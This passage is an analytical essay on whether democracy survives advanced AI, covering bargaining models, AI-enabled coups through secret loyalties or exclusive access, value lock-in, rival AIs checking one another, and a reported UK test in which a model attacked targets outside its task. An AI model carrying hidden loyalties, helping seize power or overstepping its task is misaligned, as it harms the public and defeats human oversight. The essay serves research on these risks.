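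Suppose two parties divide 100 each term by a coin toss, with 70 going to the winner and 30 to the loser, and each cares about this term and the next four. The loser can expect 30 now and an average of 50 in each later term, for a total of 230. The winner can expect 270. If they fight instead, the victor takes everything for all five terms, but the war destroys a fifth of the total, leaving 400.

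| A party's chance of winning a fight | What it expects from fighting | If it loses the toss (230) | If it wins the toss (270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 60% | 240 | Fights | Accepts |
| 70% | 280 | Fights | Fights |

Two equally strong parties obey the coin toss. A party with a 60% chance of winning a fight obeys only when the toss favours it, and a party with a 70% chance would rather fight than share power at all.

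Przeworski thinks that giving the stronger party a permanently larger share, instead of taking turns, would fail because no agreement can cover every situation. Whoever decided the remaining questions could use that power to weaken the others and then break the agreement. Taking turns stops either party from holding that power for long, though this helps less if a party can get far ahead in one term.

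Voting provides information that a coin toss can't. If people are about equally strong and equally armed, a 60–40 result shows who would probably win a civil war. The losers learn that a rebellion would probably fail, and the winners learn how many people might resist if they took too much. Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles". He notes that Condorcet, though he proved the theorem about majorities finding the truth, thought societies had adopted majority rule to keep the peace by giving authority to the side that had the force.

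Przeworski also saw that votes stop predicting who would win a fight once war becomes professional and technical. Votes still show who is angry and about what, but a ruler with a decisive military advantage may not need to care.

Armies became professional long ago, however, and elections in rich countries have mostly survived. When Przeworski wrote, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, in 1985 prices. But professional soldiers can still refuse to fire on a crowd, and governments still need the losing side to keep working. The record of rich democracies therefore doesn't show what would happen if rulers needed neither soldiers nor workers. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, also counts 320 changes of power through coups since the Second World War, compared with 555 through elections.

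Strong parties might respect elections for reasons that have little to do with voters' strength. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, argue that competitive elections let members of an elite credibly share power. Several companies or factions of similar strength might keep holding elections for this reason. Ordinary people might gain little, though, because the theory is about countries whose rulers respect election results but don't allow a free press or uphold the rule of law.

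### Sharing power to prevent a revolt

Britain's Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that ruling elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, even though the new voters wanted to tax them.

Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 100 to the poor, succeeds with probability p, and costs them 5 either way. They expect to gain

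100p − 5.

If the poor's chance of winning a revolt, p, is 0.30, a revolt is worth 25 to them, so the elite has to make concessions worth 25. If p is 0.05, a revolt is worth nothing to them and the elite can concede nothing, so the poor lose all their leverage even though they still have some chance of winning.

The elite may not be able to buy peace with money alone. Suppose it can pay at most 10 a year, because people would hide their income if taxes were higher. In a year of unrest, it pays 10 and promises the other 15 later. But if the unrest passes and p falls to 0.05, the elite no longer has a reason to pay. The poor foresee this and revolt while they can. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves, even in quiet years.

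In this model, a constant threat of revolt makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because the threat already forces the elite to keep its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

They assume that the elite can't take the vote back. They admit that coups happen, but argue that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it is hard to exclude them from politics. A wide capability gap would make this assumption less plausible. If new technology permanently cut p from 0.30 to 0.05, voters who resisted losing the vote might have no better chance than rebels.

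In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report evidence for the theory from three settings. Between 1820 and 1938, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. In Africa between 1990 and 2007, riots that followed droughts raised the probability of democratic change by about 17 percentage points. They estimate that the parties behind Britain's 1832 reform would not have won a majority without the Swing Riots, a rural uprising shortly before the 1831 election.

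They also quote the economist Roger Congleton, who disagrees. He points out that governments passed these reforms under existing constitutional rules, that in no country did a large revolt precede every reform, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. Acemoglu and Robinson think that changing values and rivalry within the elite probably mattered too, especially for women's right to vote. Elites have therefore sometimes shared power with people who weren't about to overthrow them. The evidence is about people gaining the vote, so we can infer little from it about whether rulers who stopped fearing voters would let them keep it.

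Goldstein and Salib doubt that rulers will have less to fear. Surveillance may help governments detect a revolt, but cheap, powerful weapons may help citizens threaten a government. If rulers replace their soldiers with AI agents that have goals of their own, those agents might make demands too, and poor agents might want redistribution.

Neither possibility offers ordinary people much security. If almost anyone could build a devastating weapon, a deal with most people wouldn't protect a government, because the rest could still use one. And AI agents that forced concessions from a ruler might keep the gains for themselves.

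### How many supporters a ruler needs

Rulers also need supporters, and how many they need affects how they spend public money. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed selectorate theory, which distinguishes everyone with a role in choosing the leader from the "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to keep the leader in power.

Suppose a ruler of a million people has $100 million to spend. He can build a water system worth $1,000 to every resident, or give the money to his supporters. If he needs only 1,000 generals and officials, he can pay them $100,000 each, which is far more than the water system is worth to them. If he needs just over half the population, he can pay each supporter only about $200, so the water system wins him more support.

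Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future, because democratic leaders would still need to win elections. But the theory depends on whose support actually keeps a leader in power. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader might need only the thousand people who controlled those systems, even if half a million still had to vote for him. He would then do better to pay the thousand than to build the water system.

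### When states and markets stop needing people's work

People could lose influence without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and markets serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because states and markets need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms need people as both workers and customers.

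Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that this need helped produce public education and wider political rights, because states wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, so he has to avoid doing too much harm to the families and neighbourhoods they come from.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, argues that citizens owe much of their leverage to industrialisation, which brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike. If workers produce 60% of a country's output, a general strike can stop up to 60% of production, but it would stop at most 5% if AI systems produced the other 95% without them.

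Each step away from human work may look sensible. A firm that lets AI systems make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for a manager's approval, and a country may automate its army because its rivals are doing so. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit lobbying against limits on doing so. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

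Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less reason to listen to anyone else.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in scenarios like this, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps before AI can do it, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Their reaction could slow AI down, reverse some of the changes or cause a major conflict.

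Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Resistance would have the best chance while strikes and taxes still mattered, but people who were getting richer might see no reason to resist until later.

### Can voters tax the owners of AI?

Goldstein and Salib expect voters to protect themselves through redistribution. Voters don't want to starve, and if AI displaced most workers, they would be a large part of the electorate. If the owners of AI received 95% of all income, a 60% tax on them, paid out to everyone else, would raise everyone else's share from 5% to 62%, so firms would still earn most of their money by making what ordinary people wanted.

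Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states. That comparison draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi, who wrote about states whose income comes from abroad and is collected with the help of only a few citizens, typically a Gulf state that owns its oil and sells it to foreigners. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. They add that Norway's government has stayed responsive despite its large resource wealth because it needs both voters' consent and private companies' help.

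One argument is that even if one company owned all the AI, voters could expropriate it or regulate it heavily, because its owners would be a small minority. This would slow growth but give ordinary people more.

Redistribution and expropriation both depend on the losers of a vote still obeying the result. If a parliament votes to take over the company, officials, judges and police have to carry out the order, perhaps using the company's own systems. The government may back down if the company can halt most of the country's production.

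The argument about taxes makes this problem harder to dismiss. According to that argument, people who own AI have leverage over the government because it needs their money. That leverage is widely shared if nearly everyone owns some AI. But if one company owns it all, the government depends on that company, so it is harder to believe that voters could easily expropriate it.

Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership more widely. That could work if redistribution started while workers still had leverage. They also acknowledge that democracy might work very differently if, for example, the government owned a single dominant AI system. Such a government would resemble a Gulf state, since it would own its source of income and might need few people to run it.

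Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers. It therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not that one can survive when it no longer needs most of its people. Kulveit and colleagues show that governments would then have weaker reasons to obey voters, but courts, constitutions and officials' habits might keep votes binding long after the original reasons had gone.

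### What an AI that needs nobody would leave people

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines what people could get by bargaining if votes and laws didn't protect them. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both sides. His model has two parties, people and AI, that divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it.

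People's payoff from a share x of all resources is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in people's hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so that s is 10. People then get the same 0.63 when 10x equals 1, which means they need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before.

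The AI may also need people to have resources, because their work, institutions and infrastructure keep it running. Suppose it is fully productive only if they hold at least 30%. Mohseni calls the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without them its independence, written θ. If the AI could produce 100 with all the resources and people's full support, its choices look like this:

| Independence (θ) | AI's output if it takes everything | AI's output if people hold 30% | Can a split benefit both? |
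|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | No |
| 1.0 | 100 | 70 | No |

An AI that doesn't care about people will share only if it produces more by sharing. A split that benefits both sides therefore exists through exchange alone only while

θ < 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The 30% appears here because it is larger than the 10% that people need. A more capable AI with the same independence faces the same limit, since its output rises equally with or without people's help. Several AIs competing for that help could bid up people's share, but never above 1 − θ, because beyond that point the AIs would do better alone.

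People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI in a conflict. Once fully independent, the AI produces 100 units of output without them. If a conflict would destroy 15 of those units, the AI would rather leave people up to 15% of resources than fight, and people need only 10% to stay as well off as before. If a conflict would destroy only 8, the AI would leave them less than they need. People must therefore be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. Mohseni doesn't call this mutualism, because the AI would do better if people weren't there. The leverage also shrinks as the AI grows, since damage of 15 units is 15% of an output of 100 but only 1.5% of an output of 1,000.

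### A deal worse than life before AI

People may accept a deal that leaves them worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining protects them only from doing worse than their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal, and a stronger party may be able to lower it. For example, if a buyer can take a woman's bicycle without her consent, she may accept a low price because refusing could leave her with nothing.

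Suppose the AI needs people to hold only 5% of resources instead of 30%. If bargaining failed, people would lose half their former payoff, because the AI would either take their land and energy or outbid them for these resources. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them about 5%. With s at 10, their payoff would be 0.39, or 62% of what they had before AI. They would accept, because refusing would leave them with 50% of their former payoff.

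Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of the model's parameter values. A split that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one through exchange in only 37%. Where such a split existed but wasn't reached, the AI's bargaining power kept people below their former payoff. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't forecasts.

### How much an AI would have to care

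If people have no leverage left, the model protects them only if the AI is aligned with them, meaning that it gives some weight to their payoff. That weight, α, runs from 0 for no care to 1 for caring about nothing else. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, α has to exceed

κ / (κ + 3.7),

where κ is how much the AI can produce from all the resources, and 3.7 measures how much people gain from slightly more resources when they hold a tenth of them. The required weight is about 0.21 if κ is 1, 0.96 if κ is 100, and 0.996 if κ is 1,000. These figures depend on the units used for each side's payoff, so only the rise towards 1 means much. It happens because leaving people a tenth of resources costs a more productive AI more of what it wants.

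The rise depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, so that the value of extra resources to it keeps growing relative to their value to people. If resources in people's hands became more productive as fast as the AI did, the required weight would level off below 1. An AI whose goal was easy to satisfy might also need to care much less.

Keeping AIs aligned is also a problem if those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to people and misaligned AIs leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned AIs and take half their resources, misaligned AIs lose 15% on average, so they spread more slowly than aligned ones. If monitors catch only 15%, the average loss falls to 7.5% and misaligned AIs spread faster.

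### What Mohseni assumes

Mohseni's results follow from the model, but his warning also depends on premises he doesn't prove. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, people lose more in a conflict with it, and the damage they can do shrinks relative to its output. AI may not become more independent if new tasks that only people can do keep appearing. Mohseni also acknowledges that people would keep what they had before if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them.

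The model represents people as a single party, which makes their leverage look more evenly spread than it would be. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Millions of workers competing for jobs are in this position, but a small group that controls the supply of computer chips is not. In his example, such a group makes up 5% of the population and stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92. The other 95% have to rely on the AI's care at a much lower level of independence, though this result assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

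Laws could still protect people who had lost their leverage, but someone would have to enforce those laws. If the enforcer is another AI, people's protection depends on how much that AI cares about them. Goldstein and Salib have proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that AIs gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. But according to Mohseni, their proposal leaves out the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

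Mohseni suggests binding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because terms negotiated later would reflect its greater power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites faced a similar problem when they needed to make a promise that would outlast the threat of revolt. They could secure that promise by giving people the vote, but nobody yet has an equivalent that would reliably bind an AI able to outthink the people enforcing its terms.

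### Wages below the cost of living

A capability gap, however wide, doesn't stop trade by itself, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 50 translations in a day, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 translations. The system is better at both, but it must give up two designs for each translation it does. If the person does five translations, the system saves a tenth of a day and can make 10 more designs. Both she and the system's owner gain if she receives more than the 1 design she could have made alone and fewer than 10.

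Better AI can even raise her wage. If the system became ten times better at design but no better at translation, its owner would give up to 100 designs for a day of her work. The economics writer Noah Smith used this reasoning in 2024 to argue that most people might still have well-paid jobs when AI is better at everything, because the total amount of AI will be limited. Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument, and add that people may prefer human workers for some jobs and may spend more on those jobs as they get richer.

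But the wage can't rise above the cost of replacing her. If the owner can run another copy of the system for $20 a day, five translations cost him $2, so he won't pay her more than that. Mohseni reports that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) and Pascual Restrepo (2025) reached the same result for an economy where machines can do every task. Wages there fall to the cost of computing that replaces human work.

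Trade still benefits both sides at just under $2 a day, but she can't live on it if food and rent cost $30. AI companies' demand for land and energy could also raise those costs. Smith allowed for this exception, writing that if people can turn energy into computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. Goldstein and Salib also accept that wages may fall if AI is limited by resources people need to survive. In Mohseni's model, too, people's help has to be worth more than the share of resources they need, which is a tenth in the example above.

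The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half as tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could still pull ploughs, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

People, unlike horses, can own land and shares. A landowner gains when AI companies bid up the price of land, while a tenant who has only her labour loses through lower wages and higher rent. If voters can tax landowners and AI companies, the tenant can live on her share of the revenue even if nobody needs her work. But she would depend on the stronger party to keep honouring her vote when it no longer needed anything from her.

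## Seizing power, and spreading AI capability to prevent it

If the people who controlled the strongest AI systems could ignore parliaments and courts, they could stop paying the tenant her share of tax revenue without changing any law. Researchers call this danger power concentration, meaning that a very small group, or an AI system, can make decisions for everyone else with no effective check.

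### A lead that no rival can answer

Much of this research starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead in technology or anything else that is big enough to let its holder take over the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A leader could be well ahead of each rival and still lack this advantage, because the others might defeat it together.

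If a project that spends $1 billion a year became a thousand times as productive, its output would be worth $1 trillion a year, less than half of what the world's governments spend on their armed forces. The project could dominate those governments only if it gained its advantage too quickly for them to respond, or found a weakness they hadn't thought to guard. The research organisation RAND describes a disagreement about whether rivals would wear down an early lead in advanced AI or the leader could make it permanent.

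*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. A party that leads in technology could create one by using that technology to stop everyone else from catching up. A singleton could also be a democratic world republic, and Bostrom thinks a good singleton could prevent arms races that separate states can't. He considers it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

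A country with such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't conquer the world. But some people want their own country to get far ahead in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a strategy for democracies that includes both "robust military superiority" and sharing the benefits of AI with countries that support them. A system that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its own country's army too, so citizens would have to trust whoever gave it orders.

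### Three ways AI could help a few people seize power

A coup usually needs many people to cooperate or at least stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but the units they were counting on didn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A plot is also harder to keep secret when more people are involved. If each member has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, ten people keep it secret 90% of the time, a hundred people 37% of the time, and a thousand people about once in 23,000. A plotter who could replace 990 of the thousand with obedient machines would remove most of this risk.

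In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. In the first, a leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. A head of government could present this as ordinary modernisation, since the armed forces already take orders from the top. The danger is that the new systems would follow illegal orders that many soldiers would have refused.

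In the second, the systems appear to serve an institution but secretly serve somebody else. A senior person at an AI company might have the company train this loyalty into a model that the army and civil service later adopt. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they might pass the loyalty on without further human help.

The third route is exclusive access. The people in charge of an AI project might keep its best system to themselves and use millions of copies to plan, persuade and develop weapons, while everyone else relied on older models. They could do this without building secret loyalties into the systems other people use.

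A plotter who depends on AI has to trust it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would make it much easier for an AI system with its own goals to take over, because the plotter can't easily rely on people to control the AI while using it to overpower them. This gives a careful plotter a reason to hold back, but an overconfident one might go ahead, and both he and the public would then lose control to the AI.

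### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody staged a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she described a United States in which people can still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by big technology companies. The systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. Voters get richer and see little to object to, while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what most people hear about both.

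She compares AI systems to workers. A company with the best systems might quickly become, in effect, ten or a hundred times larger than its rivals. A billionaire today can't easily turn money into a loyal workforce, because people have particular skills, dislike some tasks and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. With AI, he could just pay for more copies.

In Hadshar's account, three processes reinforce one another. People lose economic leverage, they find it harder to tell what is going on, and ambitious groups then meet less resistance. Almost everybody would lose from the result, including many members of today's elite, and she accepts that this is a strong objection to her view. But people have to notice a common threat before they can unite against it, and in her example no single day's events would bring them out to protest.

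She does not estimate how fast her scenario would unfold. It depends heavily on voters having no independent source of information, since a party that chose candidates honestly or a newspaper that exposed the bias could win them over. She also said she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range, if AI stopped improving at its late-2025 level.

### Whether such a regime could last

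Dictatorships have so far always ended or had to change. Bostrom lists several limits on the damage a badly governed state can do: other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and its citizens may see that people live better elsewhere. Hadshar makes the same point to Qureshi about Nazi Germany, which other powers conquered, and the Soviet Union, which lost a long competition with them. None of these limits would apply under a singleton, because no country would be outside its control.

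A regime could still decay from within, since rulers die and their heirs want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could prevent this too. They use "lock-in" to mean that some set of values or institutions stays in control for an extremely long time. An AI system doesn't age, and its owners can store exact copies of its goals in many places and compare them for changes.

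Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks. If the owners keep three copies and use the majority value, the chance of an error in a given digit is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if nobody outside was strong enough to interfere.

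Copying protects the goals from damage, but doesn't ensure that they were sensible to begin with. The copies would also share any mistake the system made in applying an old goal to a situation its makers never imagined. The three authors suggest that the system could consult stored copies of earlier minds about such cases. But their argument assumes that somebody has already learned to give AI systems lasting goals reliably, which nobody can yet do.

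Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history relied on lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. The 2022 paper partly fills that gap by showing why lock-in might be technically possible. It doesn't show that anyone would become dominant enough to bring it about, and no institution has ever been fully dominant. Goldstein and Salib point instead to liberal societies' record of getting past predicted crises.

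The historical record is better evidence about whether lock-in will happen than about whether people could undo it, because every society in that record faced rivals and had rulers who died.

### The argument that superintelligence ends democracy by default

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the system defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand the system over, DARPA refuses. The same would be true of any other organisation that built superintelligence first, so democracy could continue only if whoever controlled the system allowed it to.

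This could happen even if the system did exactly what its controllers wanted, so learning to align AI with its owners' wishes wouldn't prevent it. The author sees two unlikely ways to avoid it. AI might improve slowly while many people had access to it, or the system might protect people's rights against its own controllers.

The crucial premise is that a superintelligence could defeat any army. The author doesn't argue for this premise in the essay but refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI systems that escape human control.

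Several readers accepted that premise, at least for the sake of argument, and still rejected the conclusion. One pointed out that dozens of serious developers in hostile countries are racing one another, which looks more like the start of a messy contest than a monopoly. This reader also noted that overwhelming military superiority didn't let the United States govern Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. Nuclear weapons didn't lead to tyranny either, though people had expected them to. And an organisation's members may leak, sabotage or walk out if their director tries to take over the country.

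One commenter on another copy of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* expected DARPA to hand the system to the government voluntarily, or officials to step in before it was finished. The commenter added that this would be little comfort to the more than 95% of people who aren't American and would have no say in what the government did next.

### Which replies depend on human soldiers and officials

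The reply about Vietnam and Iraq is much weaker if machines can replace soldiers. A common rule of thumb is that controlling a hostile population takes 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so by this rule controlling it would have taken 500,000, more than three times as many as the Americans sent. With machines, the size of the force would depend on how many the factories could build, and voters at home would not see their soldiers die.

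American governments also wanted to leave behind a friendly state that could run itself, which requires many people to cooperate willingly. A ruler who needed nothing from the population would only have to stop people from organising.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has the same weakness. The physicists who built the bombs had no way to rule anyone, and the governments that owned them still needed soldiers and officials to arrest journalists, collect taxes and do the rest of the work of governing. AI systems might do this work.

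The reply about disloyal insiders is weakened the most, because it relies on many people having to know about the plan. The calculation with a thousand plotters shows how quickly that protection disappears as their number falls. If a thousand copies of one AI system replaced those people, the copies' choices wouldn't be independent, so nearly all of them would refuse or nearly all would obey.

Two replies are stronger. A data centre needs electricity, repairs and new chips, so the host country could cut it off. The reader who raised this distinguished two kinds of system. One is like a country full of geniuses in a data centre and would still have these needs. The other would have abilities exceeding all the resources of today's United States. He expected the second kind to take at least 5 to 15 years to arrive, long enough for democracies to adapt. His argument applies only until robots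 can run the power stations and chip factories.

How well competition among many developers guards against a seizure of power depends on whether the others are close enough to the leader in capability to resist it, and whether they would act together. It doesn't depend on human labour.

### Keeping everyone close behind the leader

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* considers how to preserve this balance deliberately. In its scheme, everyone first gets a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent. Developers then make a slightly better one and give it to everyone before improving it again. No step may be so large that the new system could defeat all the earlier ones together. A developer that kept the latest system for itself would therefore risk a conflict it couldn't win against the rest of the world.

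A rough formula shows how demanding this is. Suppose strength equals computing power multiplied by the quality of the system that runs on it. The leader has a share s of the world's computing power and a new system g times as good as everyone else's, and a fraction c of the others' computing power joins the resistance. The leader can't win as long as

g × s < c × (1 − s), so g < c(1 − s)/s.

| Leader's share of computing power | Largest safe improvement if everyone resists | Largest safe improvement if half resist |
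|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 4.5 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times | None: the leader already wins |

A leader with a tenth of the computing power has to become nine times as good before it can defeat everyone else combined. If quality doubles every year, that takes more than three years, which gives the others plenty of time to catch up. If it doubles every month, the leader needs just over three months.

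The right-hand column matters because the weak often fail to unite. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who wanted to end Aztec rule. A smallpox epidemic that the Spanish had brought also helped him. A leader much better at diplomacy than everyone else could look for similar allies.

Greater numbers may also be a poor substitute for greater capability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and chose it by vote. They played far better than most of them could have alone, but he won after 62 moves. If fights between AI systems are more like chess than a tug of war, adding older systems helps less than the formula implies.

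An AI assistant can't help its owner resist the leader if it runs on the leader's computers, because the leader can switch it off. So people would need their own hardware, or at least several suppliers that the leader doesn't control.

The author gives the gradual plan perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of working and would much prefer an international treaty to pause the development of frontier AI. The gradual plan would need a treaty too. Governments would have to stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, monitor the most advanced chips, and be able to shut down a developer that broke the rules. If they could do that, they could probably enforce a pause.

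### AI advisers for citizens, legislatures and courts

A more modest approach is to give capable AI to the people and institutions that are supposed to hold the powerful to account. Hadshar told Qureshi that she was enthusiastic about tools that help people make sense of events, and about giving several branches of government the best systems. She expects people to need these tools because AI will produce new information faster than anyone can read it unaided. Equipping journalists and supreme courts may matter more than equipping the general public.

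*Rapid fire governance*, an essay on redesigning democracy, argues that automation helps the executive by default, because AI multiplies labour and the executive already multiplies its power through its staff. The US executive branch has about two million civilian employees, while Congress and its agencies have around 30,000. The essay therefore discusses an AI-powered legislature. An AI adviser could read every contract and regulation, which no committee can do, and tell members which ones exceed the powers the legislature granted.

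It could do this only if the executive let it see the documents, since intelligence can't make up for missing records. Even with an excellent adviser, a court would still need somebody to enforce its judgments. Access to documents and enforcement are both easier to secure in advance. *Liberty by Design* warns that citizens who wait for strong AI before changing their institutions may no longer have the power to change them.

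The adviser also has to be loyal to whoever it advises. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having systems with a hidden loyalty. If the executive, the legislature and the courts all use one supplier, there is a 10% chance that all three are compromised. With three independent suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one branch is compromised rises to 27%. Using separate suppliers is therefore safer if one honest branch can stop a coup, but riskier if capturing a single branch is enough for a coup to succeed.

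Outsiders can audit models for hidden loyalties, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. But Hadshar gave Qureshi an example in which such an audit does harm. A well-meaning company might secretly keep a way to disable its systems in case a government used them to seize power. An auditor who removed it would make a coup by the company less likely but a coup by the government more likely. Government supervision of AI companies can also shift power from the companies to the government. Similarly, a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help people plotting a coup.

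### Rival AIs that check one another

Rival AI systems might expose one another's plots as well as manipulation, but only if they are independent, because two products built on one model could share the same hidden loyalty.

The rivals also must not collude. Suppose control of a country is worth 100 and the rivals would share it equally. With two rivals, each expects 50 from a successful plot, so the reward for exposing it has to be worth more than 50. With ten, each expects only 10, and any one of them can ruin the plan for the rest, so more rivals make collusion harder. But the public may struggle to offer even a tenth of the value of a country, and it won't be able to reward anyone if the plot succeeds.

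Plotters usually have trouble trusting one another, since each may cheat the others later, and this distrust helps protect everyone else. Hadshar raised the possibility with Qureshi that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could enforce an agreement for ever, a few powerful groups might divide the world's resources between them. Nobody knows whether such agreements are technically possible. They could also help weaker parties, who need promises that still hold after they have lost their bargaining power.

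Rivals that don't collude may fight. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* mentions wars between AI systems, and systems that threaten terrible harm to get their way and then carry out the threat. A balance between rival AI systems would also leave out anyone without a system to represent them, including animals.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers, developers could try to make the machines able to refuse orders, as soldiers can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that bar AI systems from helping with coups. It helps that copies of a system behave alike, because a ruler refused by one copy couldn't turn to a more compliant one.

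The first difficulty is recognising an unlawful order. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful and an AI system correctly judges 99% of both lawful and unlawful orders. Out of a million orders, it refuses 99 of the 100 unlawful ones and 9,999 lawful ones, so about 99% of its refusals are mistakes. Its commanders would soon demand changes. A short list of extreme cases, such as using force against a parliament, would cause fewer false alarms. But in a disputed election two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and a captured legislature can make almost any order legal.

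Then somebody has to stop the ruler from retraining the system. The "strong default" essay considers a superintelligence that protects democracy and that nobody can alter to do otherwise. It points out that people couldn't correct a mistake in such a system either, and raises the concern that permanently protecting today's institutions would prevent people from ever replacing them with something better. A system that only refuses to take part in a coup, and that several independent bodies can change if they all agree, largely avoids these problems. But it also protects less, since it does nothing about a ruler who uses a different system.

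A dispute in the United States shows how governments may react to such limits. Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump administration, told Persuasion that the department kept basically the same restrictions when it expanded the contract in July 2025. A senior official reviewed such contracts that autumn, and a public fight over the two restrictions followed. A government that objects to these limits in a contract would probably also object to them inside a model.

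Current AI systems don't stay within limits consistently enough to be relied on this much. Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

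### Who gets the strongest models

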